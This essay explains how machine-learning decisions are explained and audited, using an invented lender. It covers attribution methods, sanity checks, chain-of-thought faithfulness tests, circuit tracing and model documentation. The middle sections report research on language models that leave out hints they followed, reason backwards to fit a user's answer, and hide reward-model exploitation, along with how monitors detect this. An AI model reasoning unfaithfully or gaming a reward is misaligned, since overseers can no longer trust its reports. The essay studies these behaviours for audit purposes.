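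The two Shapley values add up to −0.05, which is the difference between the applicant's score and the starting point of 0.50. Two inputs require only four scores, but 30 require about a billion, so the software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

The same four scores also show how methods can give different results. A method that fills in each value on its own would give +0.20 for income and −0.10 for debt, which makes income look twice as important. A method that removes one value at a time from the finished application would give +0.05 and −0.25, which makes debt look five times as important. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a lender that tried several methods could pick the one whose reasons it found most convenient.

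The attributions also depend on the choice of comparison group. The starting score of 0.50 is an average over that group, which the final figures do not identify. Suppose the group was recently refused applicants. If the lender compared the same applicant with approved borrowers instead, the starting score might be 0.90, with 0.80 for income alone, 0.65 for debt alone and still 0.45 for both. Income would then get −0.15 and debt −0.30. Income counted in the applicant's favour in the first explanation but counts against them in the second, although the model and application are the same. A lender that publishes attributions should therefore also publish the comparison group and justify it like any other part of a claim.

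The scorecard table is a special case of this. When a model only adds up points, an input's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that input minus the group's average, which is the shortfall with its sign reversed. The commentary's two averages serve as two baselines.

### What would have changed the decision

Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Suppose another applicant scores 0.64 on the invented lender's model. For this applicant, each 1,000 less in debt adds 0.03 to the score, and each 1,000 more in annual income adds 0.02. The lender could tell them, "We would have approved your application if your debt had been 2,000 lower." It could equally say that an income 3,000 higher would have been enough.

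This has two advantages over an attribution. It needs no comparison group, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the changed application and seeing whether the score reaches 0.70. It also gives the applicant the kind of information the European court suggested.

Software finds such explanations by searching for the application x′ that is closest to the real one, x, and still passes:

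minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.70

where f is the model's score and d measures how far apart two applications are. The choice of d affects the answer much as the baseline affects an attribution. In money, a reduction of 2,000 in debt is the smaller change. But if the applicant owes 5,000 and earns 40,000, it is a 40% cut in debt against a 7.5% rise in income.

Some changes are also useless as advice. An applicant can't act on learning that the nearest approved application belongs to someone three years younger, although a validator would want to know. The software can leave out inputs that people can't change, but it may still treat linked inputs as independent. An applicant who uses savings to pay off 2,000 of debt, for example, will have less in savings, which may lower the score again.

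A counterfactual also holds only for the model that produced it. If the lender retrains the model before the applicant returns six months later, a debt of 3,000 may no longer be low enough. The lender would have to decide whether to honour the earlier statement or warn applicants that it is not a promise.

### Removing the inputs that an explanation names

Checking an attribution is harder, because there is no list of correct attributions to compare it with. A common test is to remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the score changes. If it changes no more than when inputs are removed at random, the ranking is probably wrong. In the two-input example with the first baseline, replacing the applicant's debt with values from the comparison group raises the score by 0.25, while replacing income lowers it by 0.05. Debt therefore matters more than income by this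 test, as it does by the Shapley values.

But removing an input means replacing it with something else, so the tester has to choose a baseline too. The test will tend to favour attribution methods that use the same baseline. Removal can also produce inputs unlike any in the training data. If the tester covers part of a photograph with a grey square, the score may fall because the training photographs had no such squares, even if that part of the picture had little to do with the model's original answer. Retraining the model on altered photographs reduces this problem, but the tester is then examining a different model from the one that made the decision.

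### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that does not require removing anything. A saliency map is an attribution for images that highlights the pixels supposed to have mattered most. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, redrawing the map each time. By the end the network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that depended on what the network had learned should have changed completely.

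Guided BackProp and a related method, Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. Guided BackProp works backwards through the network to find which pixels support its answer, and discards negative signals on the way. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the model. GradCAM passed the test, as did the plain gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel would change the score.

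A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. An explanation of such a network should look different from an explanation of one trained on the correct labels. The plain gradient passed this test too, but Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could easily have mistaken for a sensible explanation.

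Integrated Gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. In the first test, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, because the method multiplies its result by the image. But the map's pattern of positive and negative values almost immediately stopped correlating with that of the original map. People comparing the two maps by eye might miss a change that a numerical comparison could detect.

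Later work has used the same tests with different results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLift SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, responds to randomised weights. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the designers of HiT, an image classifier that shows which patches of a picture it relied on, ran the weight test on their own model. The maps changed a great deal, and the designers take this as a sign that the model really uses the highlighted regions.

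That conclusion is too strong, because a method that drew a new random map every time would also pass. Its maps would change whenever anyone randomised the weights. The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but it can't show that a method describes the model correctly. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods which failed these tests had done well on other measures of quality, so a validator should not rely on any single test.

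### Planting a known cause

Testers can check an explanation method by applying it to a model whose reason for a decision they already know. A lender, for example, could add a meaningless branch code to a copy of its training data, change the records so that everyone with code 7 defaults, and train a model on that copy. The testers would confirm that changing the code changes the model's decisions, then apply the explanation method to the refusal of an applicant with code 7. The method would fail if it ranked income, rather than the branch code, as the main reason.

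*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports a similar test on pictures that each contained more than one object. One model learned to identify a shape and another a digit, so the researchers knew which object each map should highlight. Both the plain gradient and Guided BackProp highlighted the correct object, and their maps differed clearly from those for a random network. The paper concludes that results of the weight test depend on the task. One possible reason is that a photograph of a single bird contains little else for a map to highlight, whether the network is trained or random.

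A validator would therefore reject Guided BackProp if they used only Adebayo and colleagues' test, but might accept it if they used only this one. Planted causes also tend to be simple and strong. A method that finds a branch code that decides every case may still miss a small drop in score caused by part-time work combined with a recent move.

### Measuring whether explanations help people

An explanation can be faithful and still not help its reader. Testers can measure whether it helps by giving people explanations of some decisions and asking them to predict the model's decisions on new cases. They can also include cases the model gets wrong and count how often people notice. Both tests need a control group that sees the same cases without explanations, because people may do well using common sense alone.

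People who can predict a model's output aren't always better at judging when to follow it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see a simple model's inputs and weights were better at predicting what it would estimate. But showing people how a model worked did not make them better at deciding when to follow it, and made them worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded people.

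At the invented lender, then, a display that suits the validator could make loan officers worse at hearing appeals. The lender would need to test the officers on appeals, using files that contain known errors. It should also test whether they overrule correct decisions, because an officer who reversed every refusal would catch all the wrong ones but would also lend to everyone the model had rightly refused.

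### When an attribution cannot answer the question

People often use attributions to predict how a score would change if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such predictions do not follow from the attributions for a large family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. With these methods, a positive value for income does not imply that a higher income would raise the score.

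The methods in this family are complete, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model just adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

A model with income as its only input shows the problem. Suppose the baseline applicant earns 20,000 and scores 0.50, while the real applicant earns 40,000 and scores 0.60. Completeness requires the explanation to attribute the whole difference, +0.10, to income. That is true whether the score rises steadily from 20,000 to beyond 40,000, or rises to 0.65 at 35,000 and then falls, passing 0.60 at 40,000. But a small pay rise would increase the real applicant's score in the first case and reduce it in the second.

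No rule for interpreting the attribution can distinguish these two models. If a rule outputs "a pay rise helps" with probability q whenever the attribution is +0.10, it is right about the first model with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q. Its average accuracy across the two models is therefore one half, the same as tossing a coin. Linearity extends the problem to models with more inputs.

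More generally, the theorem shows that a user who has only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing on a question about how a model behaves near a particular case. Even an attribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

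The result assumes that the input can vary around the case in question and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range, as it nearly always does. It also assumes a type of model flexible enough to bend in different directions between the baseline and the case. Most neural networks are flexible enough, but a linear model is not, so an attribution does reveal how a linear model behaves. The invented lender could also avoid the problem for income by proving that a higher income never lowers a score, which would rule out the second model above, but it would then know the answer without an attribution.

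The guarantee also concerns the worst case. Two models that mislead a user may exist, but lenders may not build such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets, and found that the methods can fail on average too. Simpler methods such as the gradient were often more reliable for questions about small changes.

Their advice is to decide exactly what the user needs to know, and then run the model many times to find out. To learn whether a pay rise would help an applicant, the invented lender could score the same application with every income from 35,000 to 45,000 in steps of 100, which takes 101 runs. There seems to be little reason to use an attribution instead when a model has only a handful of inputs, but images have far too many pixels for testers to try every combination.

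### Should important decisions use only readable models?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that researchers should build readable models for areas such as criminal justice and healthcare instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would amount to the model itself. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

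Rudin also co-wrote *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model and says most developers do not try to build a readable one. The paper counts a model as a black box if its calculations are too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps them secret. One of its examples is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. Under that definition, a lender's five-input scorecard would be a black box if the lender kept the points secret, so a readable model achieves little for applicants unless they can read it.

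The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and that mistakes hurt people too. If a scorecard wrongly refused five more applicants in every thousand than the invented lender's current model, those five would get an accurate explanation, but the decision would still be wrong. The lender can measure whether the scorecard is less accurate. Suppose it tried both models on its 1,000 test loans, and only the current model was right on 40 of them and only the scorecard on 30. The current model would lead by one percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The lender would then have a weak case for keeping the opaque model.

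Rudin's case is strongest for data like this, with a few inputs that each mean something, and weaker for photographs, because no one can write a useful scorecard for individual pixels. HiT is meant to be a more readable image model, but its maps show only where in the picture the evidence lies. A doctor who learns that a model relied on the upper left of an X-ray still doesn't know whether the evidence was a tumour or a hospital's watermark.

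Readable models can also mislead. Suppose that nearly all applicants have spent the same number of years at their current address as in their current job. A scorecard that gave 1 point for each year of either would produce almost the same totals as one that gave 3 points for each year at the address and subtracted 1 for each year in the job, so both would fit the training data about equally well. But a reader of the second scorecard would conclude that steady employment makes people less likely to repay, and an applicant who had recently moved house but kept the same job for ten years would score far lower on it than on the first.

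Visible weights also don't show why an input predicts repayment, or whether the records behind it were fair. Amsterdam could see what each input contributed to a Smart Check score, but the gaps between groups still reversed in the pilot. In the United States, the CFPB's commentary says that a lender must disclose a reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. The applicant then knows that the car's age counted against them, but not why an old car should make anyone less likely to repay a loan.

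## Explanations from language models

Suppose the invented lender also uses a language model to read the letters applicants send when they appeal a refusal, and to recommend whether a loan officer should reverse it. If the officer asks why, the model will write a clear paragraph of reasons. An attribution method calculates its explanation from the scores of the model it explains, but the language model generates this paragraph word by word, the same way it generated the recommendation. Nothing guarantees that the paragraph describes the computation behind the recommendation.

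A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the calculation it performed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, correctly adds 36 and 59. When asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

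Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks more like a record of the decision, because the answer comes after the reasoning and can depend on it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI.

### Planting a hint

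Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual test of written reasoning. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could sway a model whose reasoning never mentioned it. The test now usually has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
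3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

This test changes one thing at a time, as a paired test for bias does, so when the answer changes, the tester knows at least one cause without looking inside the model.

Anthropic's 2025 study used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended on the kind of hint and on who counted the acknowledgments.

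| Hint | Acknowledged, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

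The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% with the judge, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how the lender's own model would behave with applicants' letters.

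Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. If a model would have changed its answer on 6% of questions even without the hint, about a third of those changes would match the hinted option by chance. That is 2% of all runs, or about 7% of the cases that Young counted as influenced. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so it is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance.

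What a tester learns also depends on whether they read the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, the response acknowledged the hint in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in another 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who saw only the final answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases.

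An agent can also pick up a hint from a document it looks up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, 2026). They used the same wording whether the information came in the user's message or through a tool. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state a decision to tailor the answer if the information had come through the tool. They were also less likely to do so if they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes.

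Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool in seven of them and widened it in four. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Its discrimination was only 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, and giving it the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by at most 0.02.

### Is an omission a misdescription?

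*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. In tests of three small models, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Replacing that reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the text had influenced those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

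They also generated many responses to each question. With the professor hint, one model had an almost 90% chance of acknowledging it at least once in 16 attempts. A model that acknowledged the hint in only 13% of its responses would have an 89% chance of doing so, so this result does not show that the model usually acknowledges it. With metadata hints, extra attempts made little difference. An applicant gets one explanation, and European law requires it to describe the procedure "actually applied", so leaving out the deciding factor is a serious fault, whatever it is called.

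### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, makes a different objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025): the hints in Anthropic's tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing out any reasoning. It argues that if a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the important steps should appear in the text.

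To test this, METR used maths problems that the models had failed all ten times and whose whole-number answers were hard to guess. It then added clues that took some working out, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. The written reasoning plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them.

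This standard is looser than the hint test's. A model that worked through the clue but claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would pass. When METR required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also had to prompt the models to use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore, and the prompting may have made the models more likely to mention the clues.

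METR also used OpenAI's o3 to judge from the reasoning whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine solutions. If only one solution in 100 used a clue, 10,000 solutions would produce 99 correct flags and 376 false ones, so people would still have to check each flag.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, provide further evidence that a model's answer depends more on its written reasoning when the task is harder. They took questions that small models had answered correctly, planted an error in one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The planted errors differed between these tests, but when only numerical errors were used, the rate was still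 16 times higher on a harder arithmetic task (64.5%) than on school maths.

The influences that should worry the lender most may be ones that can sway a model without written reasoning, such as an applicant's name or poor spelling. METR's result therefore gives little assurance that the model's written reasoning would mention them.

Reading a model's reasoning closely may do little to show which steps affect its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models 50 times from each step of their reasoning to measure how the step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one response, two sentences suggesting a possible mistake looked about equally important, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text alone did much worse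 than the measurements would have allowed.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its reasoning was almost as similar as when its answers agreed, except with GPT-4o. A good record of correct recommendations would not show that a model's explanations are faithful, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of reasoning and the correctness of the answer.

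### Tracing the computation itself

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a network computes from its internal activity. Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because most of them take part in many unrelated computations. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a substitute for part of the network. It consists of millions of "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas, and researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature s contributes to each later feature t:

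contribution = activity of s × weight of the connection from s to t

The result is a graph that leads from the words of the prompt to the next word of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues made one for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing a sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together, these two groups activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

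The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers changed the activity inside the real model:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features left "Texas" largely unchanged, but the model no longer named a capital.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, which the researchers had found using the same prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

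The last result is the most convincing, because the hypothesis predicted a particular new answer and the model gave it.

The same method exposed a case of unfaithful reasoning. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot calculate that cosine directly. The prompt included the user's own answer, 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning changed to reach those.

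A signal inside a model may predict its behavior without causing it, so an explanation based on that signal needs to be tested by changing the signal. Jia and Mu could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would follow a planted error. But in 11,556 runs, pushing the activity along the direction used for prediction did not change what the model did.

### How much the traces cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and the published examples are chosen successes that capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage in several ways:

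- In a small 18-layer model, they replaced the original components with the substitute and compared the next word. It matched for 50% of test prompts, a set that left out the easiest predictions.
- In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a substitute with 30 million features had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.
- In one example graph, features accounted for 80% of the computation on a measure that gives credit for partial explanations, and 61% on one that rewards complete ones. The rest came from "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
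- After an intervention, the substitute and the real model changed in similar ways one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

Error nodes make a graph's output match the real model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. These figures cannot be combined into a percentage of the model's behaviour explained. Each graph covers one word of output, while a recommendation on an appeal might follow hundreds of words of reasoning.

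The original method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point. The cosine trace therefore shows how the model used the hint but not why it used it. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds a way to trace how the model selects those words but leaves many questions open. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to sentences of written reasoning and aims to detect mismatches between that reasoning and the model's internal computation.

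### What a validator can claim

Suppose the appeals model recommends upholding a refusal and gives the applicant's debts as the reason. A validator can confirm that the model wrote this and that the letter mentions those debts, but cannot conclude from the text alone that the debts caused the recommendation.

The validator can learn more by changing the letter. If the model recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs with the original letter but in only 2 of 20 when the debts are lower, the debts affected the recommendation, regardless of the reasoning the model gave. The validator could test the applicant's name in the same way. These tests provide evidence about which inputs mattered, but only for the inputs that someone thought to change.

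A hint test on the lender's own appeals would show how strongly a factor's absence from the reasoning suggests that it had no effect. Suppose a caseworker's note in the file sways 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and the reasoning mentions the note only when it had an effect. If the reasoning mentions it in 70 of those 100 cases, the note swayed 30 of the 930 recommendations that don't mention it, or about 3%. If the reasoning mentions it in only 25, the note swayed 75 of the remaining 975, or about 8%, which is only slightly below the validator's starting estimate of 10%.

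To claim that the model refused because of the debts and that the name played no part, the validator would need traces of the model the lender actually runs. A lender that rents its model usually cannot get the access needed to produce them. The traces would have to cover a random sample of appeals, predict the results of interventions in advance, and leave so little unexplained that the name could not have had an effect in the unexplained part.

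The validator would also want proof that the method finds hidden causes. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. One symptom was an unrequested verse after a poem. Suppressing the features linked to those flaws cut the probability of the verse from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, so a blind test would be stronger evidence.

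The lender could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract facts from the letter, such as a repaid debt or a new job, and leaving the decision to a scorecard whose calculation anyone can follow. The loan officer could check each fact against the letter, but would also have to look for facts that the model had left out.

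## Records that make a model's decisions traceable

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, describe accountability as a relationship in which an actor gives an account to a forum (such as a court, a regulator or the public) that can question the account and impose consequences. *FunnelAudit* (2026) adds that the forum needs a particular event to examine, a standard to judge it by, and defined authority.

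An ombudsman can hold the invented lender to account for a refusal only if someone can reconstruct the decision, the records name a person for each choice that led to it, the ombudsman can ask that person for reasons, and someone has the power to correct the decision.

### Reconstructing one refusal

Suppose an applicant complains in September about a refusal in March. The application form gave an annual income of 31,000 from two jobs. The lender kept these invented records:

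| Record | In this case | Without it, nobody could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2 | whether the same model would give the same score again |
| Training data version | Loans up to December 2025 | whether the model learned from records that the lender now knows to be wrong |
| Input as processed | Income of 27,000 | whether the software changed the figures on the form |
| Threshold in force | 0.70, set by the credit-risk manager | whether the score was too low on that day, and who chose the limit |
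| Output | 0.66, declined | whether the refusal came from the model or from a person |
| Human changes | A named loan officer upheld the refusal on appeal, without writing down why | who reviewed the case, and whom to ask about it |
| Explanation given | "Income too low for this loan" | whether the lender told the applicant the real reason |

The software had dropped the income from the second job. When the lender reran version 3.2 with an income of 31,000, the score was 0.73, so the applicant should have got the loan. The explanation accurately described the calculation, but the calculation used the wrong income.

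If the lender had kept the form but not the processed input, it could still have found that the score of 0.66 was wrong, but not why. It also couldn't have searched its records for other applicants whose second job was missing from the processed input. The unrecorded reasons for the appeal decision are harder to recover, because the officer may not remember the case six months later.

Cobbe and colleagues stress that records must capture what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from written procedure. The lender's manual might require officers to check payslips on every appeal, but the lender would need a log to know whether this officer opened them. They also warn against recording everything, because reviewers may be unable to find what matters in a huge file and detailed records about people create privacy risks. The lender therefore has to decide who may see each record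 and how long to keep it. If it deleted records after three months, the ones for this case would be gone before the applicant complained.

### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and logs

Several standard documents cover different parts of this history. The headings below for datasheets and model cards come from the original proposals, as Cobbe and colleagues list them.

| Document | Subject | What it should contain |
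|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | One dataset | Why and how people collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, its uses, distribution and maintenance |
| Model card | One trained model | Model details, intended use, relevant groups and conditions, performance measures, test data, training data, results broken down by group, ethical considerations, caveats |
| System card | The model with its software and safeguards | Components, access controls, logging, test results, known failures, changes since release |
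| Inventory | All of an organisation's AI systems | Each system's purpose, owner, supplier, current version and last review |
| Event log | Each decision | The records in the previous table, with times |

A good datasheet for the lender's past loans would record who decided that a borrower had defaulted and by what rule. The model card should state that the lender tested the model on salaried adults.

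AI laboratories now publish system cards for major models, but *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most focus on the model and leave out matters such as access controls, logging and data retention. Few developers update the cards with failures discovered after release.

Only the event log, which the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems, describes what happened to a particular applicant. Even a complete log may cover only the lender's own systems. If the credit agency supplied a wrong debt figure, someone has to trace it back through the agency's systems and forward to any other lenders that received it. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes recording these data flows across whole chains of systems.

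### How complete the documents are

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. More than 90% covered the model's design, performance measures and computing needs, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability. *MetaGAI* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of about 32,000 cards by Liang and colleagues found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. The results on evaluation may differ because naming a performance measure is easier than describing a proper test.

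*ES-Trace* (2026) checked the model cards of 26 models that write code for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as data governance and labour. For 55% of the combinations of model and aspect, the card contained no evidence.

Published test results often lack the details needed to check them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

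The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main general-purpose model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Five of the largest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

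| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Release, including updates | 69% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Basic information about the model | 38% |
| Risks | 32% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Computing power used | 26% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Size, content and availability of the data | 15% |

A bank that rents one of these models could therefore usually find out how it may use the model, but not what data the model was trained on. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score came from memorised answers.

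The average had fallen from 58 in 2024, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. There were some real reversals, however. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

A point in the index means a company disclosed something, not that the disclosure is true. The scores are for models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced.

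### Which version made the decision?

The lender's log lists the model as "3.2", but a developer could change the model and keep the name. A hash, a short code calculated from the model's file, is a safer identifier because changing a single weight produces a different code. If the hash in the March record matches that of the archived file, the lender can be confident that it is rerunning the right model.

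An AI system's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and settings as well as its model, so a hash of the model alone is not enough to trace a decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) reviewed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software and run AI models, and found none that records a hash covering all of these parts by default. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for running models and agents give each combination a version number, but the same number can later refer to a different combination.

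Azarang also describes an organisation that approved the release of an AI system based on 14 test records. In all 14, the field that should have identified the tested system was empty, and none of the automatic checks had detected this. The tests may have been sound, but nobody could show that they applied to the system being released.

Customers who rent a model are in a weaker position because they never have the file. *Silent Updates*, a study cited by Azarang, looked at nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models for others. None published information that would let an outsider verify that the company was running the model described in its documentation.

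### Proofs about a secret model

Cryptography offers a way to check a model without seeing it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct while keeping some of the numbers in it secret. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, explain how this works for AI models:

1. The company makes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a code that fixes them without revealing them.
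2. It expresses the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications. The customer knows the model's general design, but not its weights.
3. The company runs the model on the customer's input and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. The customer checks the proof. In *NanoZK* (2026), this includes comparing the commitment with the one the company announced for that model.

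The proof works because a false formula rarely passes a check at a random point. Suppose a company claims that h(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy adds up to 9 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. It sends the customer the sum over y, with x left as a variable: h(x, 0) + h(x, 1) = 7x + 1. The customer confirms that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9 (1 + 8), then picks a random x, say 4, where the formula gives 29.

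The company must now support that number, so it sends h(4, y) = 13y + 8. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 8 and 21, which add up to 29. The customer picks a random y, say 3, computes h(4, 3) = 47, and checks this single value against the commitment.

A company that falsely claimed a total of 10 might send 8x + 1 instead of 7x + 1. The two formulas agree only at x = 0. In real systems, the customer picks x from an enormous range and would almost certainly pick a value other than 0. The company would then have to send a second false formula, and would almost certainly fail the final check. To prove an answer from a neural network, the company repeats this exchange for each layer, from the output back to the input.

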